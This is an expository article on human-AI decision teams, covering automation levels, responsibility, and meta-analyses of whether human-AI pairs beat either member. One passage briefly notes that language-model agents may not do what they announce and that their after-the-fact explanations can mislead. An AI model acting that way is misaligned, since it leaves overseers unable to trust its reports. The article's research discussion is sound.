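# Human-AI Teams: How Work and Responsibility Are Shared in Joint Decisions

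## How people and AI systems divide a decision

A human-AI team, or hybrid, is at least one person and one AI system contributing to the same decision or piece of work. For example, radiologists read scans alongside image classifiers, drivers supervise cars that steer themselves, and programmers check code that a language model wrote. Research on such teams began with aviation in the mid-twentieth century and now spans human factors (the study of how people work with machines), computer science, information systems, philosophy and law. Much of it concerns whether a person and an AI system decide better together than either would alone, and who is responsible for the decision when it turns out badly.

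To decide on an application for a $20,000 loan, a bank has to gather information about the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, analyse it to estimate the chance of default, and choose whether to lend and at what rate. If it decides to lend, it then has to act by sending the offer and paying out the money. The bank can divide this work between a loan officer and an AI system in at least four ways.

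The system can advise the officer by estimating the risk and recommending an answer, which the officer reads with the file before deciding. The bank can instead let the system approve or refuse the easy applications by itself and pass the rest to the officer, under a rule computer scientists call deferral. In a takeover arrangement, which suits work that unfolds over time, the system interviews the applicant online, asks for missing documents and quotes rates, while the officer watches and takes control if the conversation goes wrong. Under delegation, the officer gives the system the whole job, gets back a finished credit report and a draft letter, and checks both before signing.

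Each arrangement contains a hand-off, where a decision, a case, control or finished work passes between a person and an AI system. The legal and ethics scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum use "handoff" in a related sense, for the transfer of a function from one kind of actor to another. Banks can also combine the arrangements, for instance by letting the system decide the easy cases and attach a recommendation to each case it passes to a person.

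Whether the pairing is worth having depends on whether it is compared with the person alone or also with the AI alone. Suppose that the officer alone judges 70 of 100 applications correctly and the AI system alone 80, and that the bank could somehow learn the right answer for every one. If the two together get 76 right, the result is augmentation, which means that the pair does better than the person alone, whether or not it beats the AI alone. If they get 84 right, the result is synergy, which means that the pair does better than either alone. Many papers call synergy complementarity. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is the more accurate of the two, because the person can follow its advice every time. The officer would then rise from 70 to 80 while adding nothing, and the bank would need some ethical or legal reason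 to keep an officer in the process.

### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known description of how far a machine takes over comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control unmanned vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Murky water and delayed signals made it hard for an operator to steer each movement, so engineers wanted a computer to carry out short stretches of work under a person's supervision. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels of how much is left to the computer. The table paraphrases these levels, using the compact form from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), and gives a loan example for each.

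| Level | What the computer does | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer works from the paper file |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | It lists every loan the bank could make |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shortlists three loans |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends five years at 9 percent |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It sends the offer once the officer clicks "approve" |
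| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the offer at noon unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the offer and notifies the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The officer can look the offer up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the case | The officer hears of some offers |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | No officer is involved |

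The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks. If the officer is busy or away from the desk, nothing happens at level 5, but the offer goes out at level 6.

A single number also leaves out how much the person knows about the case. Two banks may both run at level 4, one with an officer who phoned the employer and read the bank statements, the other with an officer who has seen only a summary compiled by the system. The second officer is formally just as free to choose but knows much less. To address this, Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. They wanted designers to choose among the resulting profiles first by the effect on the person, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and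 loss of skill, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong outcome. They chose this order because they believed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer who automates one stage also alters the human work at the others.

Advice fits the scheme easily. Gathering and analysis are highly automated, the choice is somewhere between levels 2 and 4, and the person usually acts. The other arrangements fit less well, because a profile describes a system at one moment and for one kind of case. The level of a deferral system depends on the case. It is 7 or above for the easy applications and 4 or lower for the ones the system passes on. In a takeover arrangement, the level changes over time. It is high at all four stages until the officer steps in, and then drops at most of them at once. Delegation is harder to place. The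 system gathers, analyses, chooses and drafts with nobody approving the individual steps, which suggests level 7 or higher. But nothing leaves the bank until the officer approves the finished report, which puts the job as a whole at level 5. Both readings are correct, and the practical difficulty of delegation is that one approval at the end has to cover dozens of choices the officer never saw.

Engineers working on the undersea manipulators also distinguished between sharing and trading control. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and they trade control when one hands the task over completely to the other. Advice is mostly sharing, while deferral, takeover and delegation are trades. After a trade, whoever receives the task has to find out what state it is in.

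### From Fitts's list to human-AI teaming

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is older than the ten levels. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report edited by the psychologist Fitts (1951) for the American board planning future air traffic control, compared the strengths of people and machines in eleven statements. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

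Read literally, the list is a method for assigning each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. Some entries have since moved from the human side to the machine side. No bank today relies on its officers to remember customers' repayment histories, and lenders use statistical models because the models find patterns in those histories. Fitts and his nine co-authors expected such changes, and wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

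Later critics of the Fitts list objected more to its method than to its entries. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects their complaints. They said the list leaves out motivation, fatigue and job satisfaction, and has no place for tasks that both sides do well or that neither does well. They also objected that it fixes the division in advance, when the better performer may change from minute to minute. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made the most fundamental objection, that people and computers do not have fixed strengths. They argued that handing a task to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, so the designer cannot replace a person with a computer and assume that the rest stays the same.

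De Winter and Dodou still defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory of which functions end up automated. They find it simple, general and roughly right, since automation follows where machines outperform people. They also show that the 1951 report described several of the problems that Lisanne Bainbridge later named the ironies of automation. Their argument succeeds as a defence of a scientific theory, but it does little for the bank. The list would assign the default estimate to the machine and the judgment to the officer, but it doesn't help predict whether an officer who has just read the machine's estimate will still exercise any judgment.

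In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) based a division of labour between people and computers on his own working day as a scientist. In 1957 he tried to record how he spent his working hours, and reported that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours converting six experiments on speech intelligibility to a common measure, and a few seconds reading off the answer. This is thin evidence, as Licklider admitted, because he was both the investigator and the only subject. He proposed that people would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria, judge results and handle the very improbable cases, while computers would retrieve, calculate, plot, simulate and test.

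Much of that resembles Fitts's ideas, but Licklider wanted people and computers to work together while the problem was still taking shape, so that the computer would reveal flaws in the person's reasoning as it developed. He contrasted this with systems that, he wrote, were meant to be fully automatic but fell short, and kept human operators mainly for functions that had proved infeasible to automate. Some arrangements in which a person supervises a machine still fit that description.

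Licklider's central forecast was one of augmentation, that the partnership would perform intellectual work much more effectively than "man alone". He expected the partnership to be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be capable of much independent thinking of military significance by 1980, which would leave perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Licklider reserved the generation of alternative hypotheses for people, but *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the things an AI system can contribute to a team.

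After Fitts, human-automation researchers such as Sheridan and Parasuraman mostly studied trained operators supervising a machine in cockpits, control rooms and vehicles. They learned a great deal about attention, workload and trust, but wrote less about organisations and even less about who should take the blame. De Winter and Dodou add that many of the more detailed models for allocating functions were never used outside the laboratory. One model calculated a driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road to time the messages on a dashboard, and they doubt that its numbers would be accurate on a real road.

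Newer communities introduced newer terms, which Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues distinguish by emphasis in *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*. "Symbiosis" stresses the integration of the two sides, and "mixed-initiative" stresses how agency is distributed between them. "Cooperation" stresses mutual benefit despite separate goals, while "collaboration" stresses common goals. "Hybrid" stresses a blending of processes more than of results. They counted papers related to human-computer interaction, excluding robotics, and found that "collaboration" and "hybrid" had grown fastest and in parallel. They concluded that authors were using the two terms as synonyms.

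One of the two main uses of "hybrid" comes from AI research. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and reaches goals "unreachable by either humans or machines alone". Akata and colleagues set four challenges: building systems that work in synergy with people, learn from and adapt to them, behave ethically and responsibly, and can share and explain their goals and strategies. Under this definition, a pair that performs worse than its better member would alone does not count as hybrid intelligence. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but it leaves open how often real pairs meet the definition. On responsibility, Akata and colleagues ask mainly how to build systems that behave well. They also list strict liability for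 manufacturers, a reversed burden of proof and compulsory certification among the possible legal answers, and they call liability an unsolved challenge.

In information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing, a "human-AI hybrid" is a workplace arrangement in which people and AI systems carry out a joint task. *Designing Human-AI Hybrids* (Mayer, Schüll and colleagues, 2024) uses a description from Rai and colleagues (2019), a dynamic interplay between human and AI capabilities. Earlier researchers had developed typologies and frameworks mostly by reviewing other papers. Mayer and colleagues studied four projects: a search tool for technicians who repair farm machinery, a language-model assistant for new employees, a system that predicts free parking for truck drivers, and a platform that warns logistics staff of supply crises. They identified nine challenges and nine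 good practices from eleven interviews and 41 documents. Because they chose only completed projects that were considered successful, their study describes what the builders of working hybrids did but does not show how often hybrids fail or whether projects that skipped these practices would have done worse.

"Human-AI teaming" borrows from research on human teams. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) mapped citations between papers and found five clusters: human variables, task variables, the explainability of AI, AI-driven robots, and the effect of an AI's performance on how people see it. Across the clusters they found no consistent definition or name. Some authors write "human-autonomy teaming", for example, where "autonomy" could mean the person's, the machine's or a property of the relationship. Engineering questions dominated,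 and the team as a unit received less attention than the term "teaming" would suggest. Shi and colleagues have audited how papers use the word "team". *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of human-AI teaming, places the subject within human-computer interaction and computer-supported cooperative work, and treats teams with physical robots as a branch with extra problems of space and bodily safety.

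### The dispute over whether an AI can be a teammate

Researchers who call an AI system a teammate usually expect it to meet certain requirements. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two. People must be able to see what the system is doing and what it will do next (observability), and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need to intervene (directability). *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) adds three more. The parties must anticipate each other's actions well enough to plan around them (mutual predictability), share knowledge and assumptions (common ground), and agree, usually tacitly, to work together (the "Basic Compact").

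These requirements describe failures that engineers had already encountered. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew, who may learn of the problem only when the autopilot reaches its limit and they have to take over. The autopilot is doing its job, but it lacks observability. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which Klein and colleagues expect to go off too early or too late in most situations. The requirements can also conflict. A system that adapts to its user's habits may serve that user better but become harder to predict, which gives the user a reason to stop adapting to it.

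The Basic Compact requires more than the other items on the list. People who enter one accept shared goals, give up some short-term aims of their own, repair misunderstandings and give notice before they drop out. The objection to the word "teammate" is that a tool has no commitments. It has nothing of its own to give up for the team, cannot make a promise or break one, and cannot be held to account. A loan officer who agrees to review a file by Friday and forgets can apologise, explain, and lose the job. The bank can switch off its scoring system, but that is maintenance rather than a way of holding the system to account.

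Klein and colleagues concede much of this. They wrote that "no form of automation today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compacts that people make, and they thought future systems might join a team as a young child or a novice does. An agent built on a language model can now do some of what they found missing, such as announcing a plan, reporting that a step has failed and taking a correction in ordinary words. But the agent may not do what it announced, and Gonzalez and colleagues warn that the explanations such models give after the fact can mislead.

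Gonzalez and colleagues defend the term "teaming" on narrower grounds. They use it to mean working interdependently toward shared objectives, without implying human-like agency, and they hold that AI systems cannot be morally responsible for harm. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, likewise want machines to work "less like tools and more like teammates". To achieve this, they focus on interdependence, the ways in which each side's work relies on the other's. Akata and colleagues regard this approach as proven because a team that used it came second in a robotics contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, but one result is not enough to tell whether the team did well because of the approach or because of its members' skill.

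Once both sides define "team", they disagree less than the word suggests. Designers can build observability, predictability and directability into a system, and experimenters can measure them, even if the system has no commitments. The two sides still disagree about how the label affects people. Berretta and colleagues favour it partly because employees may accept an AI system more readily, and feel better about working with it, when they see it as a teammate. An objector could reply that an officer who sees the scoring system as a colleague may also come to feel that it shares the blame. Used carefully, "team" describes how people and AI systems coordinate without implying anything about the AI's moral standing.

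### Four senses of responsibility

Fitts and colleagues described their problem as "dividing responsibility between men and machines", by which they meant dividing tasks. Gonzalez and colleagues use the word differently when they write that AI "cannot bear responsibility". The word has at least four senses. Causal responsibility is having contributed to an outcome. Role responsibility is having a duty attached to a position. Moral responsibility is being open to praise or blame. Legal responsibility is being liable in law.

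Suppose the AI system misreads a pay slip, records half the applicant's actual income and recommends refusal, and the officer signs. The system, the officer and whoever decided that the software was accurate enough to use all contributed to the refusal. The officer had a duty to check the file, but whether the officer deserves blame depends on facts such as whether the pay slip was on the screen and whether the bank allowed ten minutes or forty seconds for each file. The bank may have a legal obligation to the applicant even if the officer did nothing wrong.

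Gonzalez and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and sign off on consequential decisions, while AI systems keep records that an auditor can inspect. This rule settles role responsibility by naming who must sign off. The rule alone does not give that person the time, information or authority that would make it fair to blame them for wrongly approving a decision.

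## How often the pair beats the better of the two

In the loan office example, the officer alone gets 70 of 100 applications right, the AI system gets 80, and the two together get 76. This is augmentation without synergy, because the pair beats the officer but not the AI system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found much the same pattern on average in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of many experiments on human-AI teams.

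Each pair was compared with the person alone to test for augmentation, and with the better of the two members to test for synergy. The better member is the one with the higher overall score, so a pair can achieve synergy without being right on every case that either member gets right. Choosing the higher of two measured scores slightly favours the baseline, because part of its lead may be luck. This matters most when the person and the AI have almost the same score.

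Experimenters score performance in different units, such as percent correct, seconds or marks out of seven. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) ÷ s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between participants, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for overestimation in small samples. Suppose s is 10 applications in the loan office. With many officers J is close to 1, so g is (76 − 70) ÷ 10 = 0.6 for augmentation and (76 − 80) ÷ 10 = −0.4 for synergy. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For measures where lower is better, such as time, Vaccaro and colleagues reversed the sign, so a positive g always favours the pair. Because g depends on the spread among participants, it does not translate directly into percentage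 points. The same shortfall of four applications would give −0.8 if s were 5.

### The results of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. A paper qualified only if it reported how the person alone, the AI alone and the pair performed. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since many experiments had several conditions or measures. The table gives the main estimates of g, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

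| Comparisons | Effect sizes | Pair against the better of the two (synergy) | Pair against the person alone (augmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
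| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

The overall loss does not depend on any one study. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out each effect size, experiment or paper in turn, the estimate for synergy stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. They found no sign that journals had favoured studies with high synergy, but they did find signs of this bias for augmentation, where smaller studies reported larger gains, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

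But the average is a poor guide to any single experiment. Almost 98 percent of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. Among the 315 comparisons that used decision tasks and measured accuracy, the pair beat the better of the two in 140, or 44 percent. That count includes any win by the pair, however small, so some may be luck, but it shows that synergy is fairly common in the laboratory.

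Across all 370 comparisons, the pairs did somewhat better than the AI alone (g = 0.30, though the interval just includes zero) and clearly better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two. These results are compatible because the better member changes from one experiment to the next. Where the person was better, the pair beat the AI by a large margin (g = 2.20), which raises the pairs' average advantage over the AI.

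Decision tasks asked participants to choose among fixed options or give a number, and creation tasks asked for something open-ended, such as a text. The gain on creation tasks was based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference in results between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally because part of it needs human insight and part is routine work that an AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

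The largest difference in the table is between cases where the person was better alone and cases where the AI was. People who were better than the AI gained from its help, but adding a person to an AI that was better lowered accuracy. When the person was better, the two baselines are the same, so the figures in the last row differ only because the statistical model estimates them together with the row above. When the model is fitted to those 121 comparisons alone, both figures are 0.39.

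Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the pair 69 percent. The AI was also right 73 percent of the time when classifying images of birds, but people alone reached 81 percent and the pair 90 percent.

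On the hotel reviews, the pair scored four percentage points below the AI, so for every 100 reviews, participants overrode correct AI answers four more times than they corrected wrong ones. On the birds, corrections outnumbered these mistaken overrides by 17 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suppose that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. That is plausible, but the two tasks differ in other ways too. People and the AI may have made mistakes on different birds but on the same reviews, in which case even people who judged well when to trust the AI would have been able to correct fewer of its mistakes on the reviews.

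Explaining the AI's output and showing its confidence made no detectable difference to synergy, though researchers had studied both heavily. Synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a potential sign of progress, but they tested each feature separately, so the trend could equally reflect a change in the tasks or models that researchers chose. For example, synergy averaged −0.02 in studies with deep learning models and −0.59 in those with simpler models.

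### What the sample left out

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The figure of −0.23 is therefore mostly a result about advice. It provides little evidence about deferral, takeover or delegation, where a person may see only some of the cases or only the finished product.

Only three of the experiments fixed in advance which parts of the work the person and the AI would do. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI system used to assess a patient, and the system then made the assessment. The combination was 93 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for the therapists alone and 87 percent for the AI alone. In another, a model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were 84 percent accurate, compared with 67 percent for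 people alone and 75 percent for the AI alone. In the third, people edited an AI-written summary, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. Together the three experiments give a synergy of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. These results make dividing the work in advance worth testing, but three experiments are too few to establish that it works.

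The entry rule also excluded any task that either the person or the AI could not do alone. If a blind person and an image-recognition system can sort photographs only by working together, there is no "person alone" score, so the rule excludes the experiment. A partnership may add the most in such cases.

### The same loss with generative AI

The sample ended in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so it missed most of the research with language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), a little lower than before. Synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), but −0.20 after they removed eight experiments with extreme results, so the size of the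 loss is less certain than its direction.

This time, papers could qualify without testing the AI alone, and most did not test it. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allow a comparison with the better of the two. The rest, more than nine-tenths of the evidence on people working with generative AI, cannot show whether the AI would have done better by itself. The experiments that did test the AI alone may also differ from those that did not.

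As in the earlier analysis, AI helped people most where it outperformed them, which it did mainly on decision tasks. Synergy was higher where the person and the AI did different parts of the work, consistent with the tentative evidence from the three earlier experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a finding to investigate further. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in ways that affect synergy.

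Studies in medicine show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams beat both members less often than expected. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who worked with a language model averaged 85 percent on diagnostic cases when the model gave its opinion first and 82 percent when the clinician did. Clinicians with ordinary resources averaged 75 percent. The model alone scored 90 percent, but its lead over the pairs was too small to rule out chance. There are exceptions, such as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) call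 the general shortfall in team performance the "synergy gap".

Better models may not close this gap. As models improve, the AI becomes the better member on more tasks, and the 2024 analysis found that pairs did worse than the AI alone on such tasks. If this pattern holds, pairs in which the person makes the final decision will score higher than they do now but fall short of the AI more often.

### Whether participants could learn when to trust the AI

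A person can learn which advice to trust only by finding out which advice was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-read all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the correct answer during the main task in only 10 of them, usually after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback, whereas a loan officer may use the same scoring system for years. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online.

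Berger and colleagues then re-analysed the 370 effect sizes. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output. Synergy was then 0.30 with feedback (95 percent interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

They suggest that explanations and feedback might work together because an explanation gives the person a cue about the AI's answer, and feedback shows whether that cue is reliable. Suppose the scoring system recommends refusing several applicants because they changed jobs recently. An officer who never learns what happened to such applicants can judge only whether the reason sounds convincing, but one who learns that many of them repaid can start to discount it. On this view, the earlier finding that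 explanations do not help is an average over many experiments in which participants could not check the explanations and a few in which they could.

The evidence for this is thin. The estimate of 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes, and according to Berger and colleagues' own list, only four of the ten papers with feedback gave any explanations. The two groups of researchers also counted different numbers of effect sizes involving explanations, 142 in the 2024 paper and 172 in the re-analysis. The main weakness is that the comparison is correlational. No experiment assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to go without, so the tasks in the four papers may just have suited people better. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding each feature from the original analysis to their model in turn, and the direction of the effect did not change. They agree that only experiments that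 deliberately vary feedback can settle the question.

Learning can also improve a pair's score without producing synergy. In three datasets that recorded every case, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards a better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals. For the pair to beat the AI's own score, the person has to learn which of the AI's answers are wrong, not only that it is usually right.

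How much of this carries over to real work depends on how good the feedback is. Berger and colleagues expect people to learn when feedback is accurate and quick, and to struggle when it is late or noisy. Lending is closer to the second case, because a loan may take years to go bad and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Participants who see the right answer after every case get feedback that many professionals never will.

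### Different arrangements under the word "team"

A pooled estimate is meaningful only to the extent that its studies are similar, and papers on human-AI teams cover quite different things. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 such papers in full. Based on titles and abstracts, 74 had looked like core studies, which offer direct evidence about people working with AI in an identifiable arrangement. After the full reading, they moved 36 of the 74 out of the core and four of the other 12 papers in. Sixteen of the 36 helped explain a mechanism without reporting a suitable arrangement, twelve were background or theory, and eight did not make clear who was working with whom.

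Of the papers Shi and colleagues could classify, 27 studied one person with one AI and 23 studied several people working together with an AI. Both kinds of paper used the vocabulary of teams, including 14 of the 27 with only one person. The distinction matters because some results have no meaning for a single person. Shi and colleagues compare a study in which endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with AI support to one in which physicians and nurses worked in four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. Only the intensive-care study can show whether colleagues speak up or know who has which expertise. The endoscopy study, which is also in the 2024 meta-analysis, is good evidence about AI advice to a doctor but provides none about coordination among doctors.

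Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Without this detail, a reader cannot tell whether a group's result came from people checking each other or from the AI influencing them all. For example, if two loan officers refuse the same application and only one saw the AI's recommendation, their agreement is some evidence that the refusal was right, but if both saw it, they may both have repeated the AI's error.

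These points don't overturn the estimate of −0.23, but they limit it to individuals who receive advice, because Vaccaro and colleagues took the individual person as their unit of analysis and nearly all their systems left the decision with a person. The estimate is not evidence that AI makes hospital teams or lending departments worse. Shi and colleagues propose that reviewers pool two results only if the people had similar relationships with each other and with the AI, and both results concern the same level, such as one person's accuracy or a whole team's.

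Their audit also has limits. They chose the 86 papers because confusion seemed likely there, so the proportion that left the core does not describe the whole field. Their coders also often disagreed before a lead researcher settled the labels. One pair, for example, agreed on the kind of arrangement in 9 of 16 papers, and another pair in 7 of 15. This disagreement makes the exact counts less reliable, but it also supports the main complaint, because trained readers could not easily tell what the papers had studied.

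The audit also bears on the 2026 meta-analysis, in which AI agents searched for papers, screened them, read them and extracted the figures. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They also had a model from a different company repeat a sample of the decisions, and it agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions. Shi and colleagues found that models from different companies can agree on a wrong answer. They gave two such models the titles of their 86 papers, with abstracts where available, and ran each model twice. All four runs agreed on whether to include 53 of the papers, but for 17 of those the answer differed from the result of reading the full text. The agents in the 2026 analysis read the full text of every paper that passed screening and that they could obtain, so the main risk is that they rejected relevant papers during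 screening.

### Whether the better of the two is the right standard

Some researchers accept the figures but dispute the baseline. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* file for the 2024 paper, one anonymous referee argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work to catch rare, serious errors, not to raise average performance. The referee expected that pairs would seldom beat AI on average as it improves, but argued that a person may still be worth having to catch errors, since even one in a thousand can cripple a software system.

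A pair can make more mistakes than the AI alone and still lose much less money. In the loan office, the AI alone makes 20 mistakes in 100 applications and the pair makes 24. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs the bank $500, but one of the AI's mistakes is a $20,000 loan to a fraudster who repays nothing. The AI's mistakes then cost $29,500 (19 × $500, plus $20,000). If the officer catches the fraud and the pair's 24 mistakes are all ordinary, they cost $12,000.

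Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point. They added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by their consequences, and they wrote that augmentation is also an appropriate measure for high-stakes work. The recommendation answers the objection better than the remark about augmentation. Augmentation compares the pair with the person alone instead of with the better of the two, but if the score is still average accuracy, the fraud counts as one mistake among many. The objection also does not show that people catch rare errors. Most of these experiments did not measure that benefit, and someone would have to measure it before a bank could rely on it.

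Another referee questioned the term "weak synergy", which an earlier draft used for cases where a pair beat the person alone. The referee pointed out that Google, Word and Photoshop also help people do better, and that synergy ought to benefit both sides. The revised paper uses the term "human augmentation" instead.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that synergy is valuable but should not be the only standard for judging a pair. They start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They apply this theory to a person and an AI system working together under a fixed procedure, so a patient, an applicant or a regulator is justified in accepting the pair's answer if the procedure is reliable. They describe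 synergy as "evidential rather than constitutive". A record of synergy is evidence that the procedure is reliable, because it shows that neither member would have done as well alone.

Their argument depends on showing that synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI system never makes a mistake on some task, no pair can beat it, so synergy is impossible, yet a person who always follows it is using a highly reliable procedure. An officer who is right 40 percent of the time and a system that is right 45 percent of the time achieve synergy if they reach 50 percent together, but no applicant should accept decisions made that way.

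Ferrario and colleagues also list limits of the usual yes-or-no test for synergy. It requires knowing the correct answers, so it can only describe past cases and can't help an officer decide whether to follow the AI on the current file. A good overall score can hide poor results for one group of applicants. A gain of one case in a thousand passes the test just as a gain of one in five does, and the result doesn't reflect the resources needed for the gain, such as an extra hour on every file. They therefore want researchers to aim for synergy that does not overburden the people involved, and to report the size of any gain, the resources it requires, whether it lasts after the AI is updated, and how well the organisation trains its staff and monitors results.

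On this reading, the negative averages do not by themselves discredit the procedure, because a pair that fails to beat its better member may still be reliable enough for an applicant to accept its decisions. The bank, however, can compare procedures before adopting one. If the AI alone is more accurate than the pair, the bank needs another reason to keep the officer, such as the frauds the officer catches or a duty to the applicant that only a person can carry out.

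## The conditions under which combining two judgments improves accuracy

When a loan officer and an AI system give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are either both right or both wrong. If the final decision always follows an answer they agree on, the pair can be more accurate than its members only where they disagree. The size of the gain depends on how often they disagree and how often the pair settles those disagreements correctly.

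### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose the officer and the system each judge 80 of 100 applications correctly and their errors are independent, meaning the officer is no more likely to be wrong on an application that the system gets wrong. Both are right on 64 applications (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 32, and each is right on half of those. If the bank settles every disagreement by coin toss, the pair gets 64 + 16 = 80 right on average, the same as either alone. If it settles 70 percent of the disagreements correctly, the pair gets 86.4 right on average. The pair can get at most 96 right, because both are wrong on the remaining 4.

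In practice the errors are seldom independent. The officer and the system may read the same file, and a forged pay slip can fool both. Error correlation, written ρ, is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the two are wrong on exactly the same cases. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If the officer and the system each have an error rate of 0.2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Each is as accurate as when their errors were independent, but they disagree half as often.

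| Out of 100 applications | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| They disagree | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Pair's score if a coin settles disagreements | 80 | 80 |
| Pair's score if it settles 70 percent correctly | 86.4 | 83.2 |
| Ceiling | 96 | 88 |

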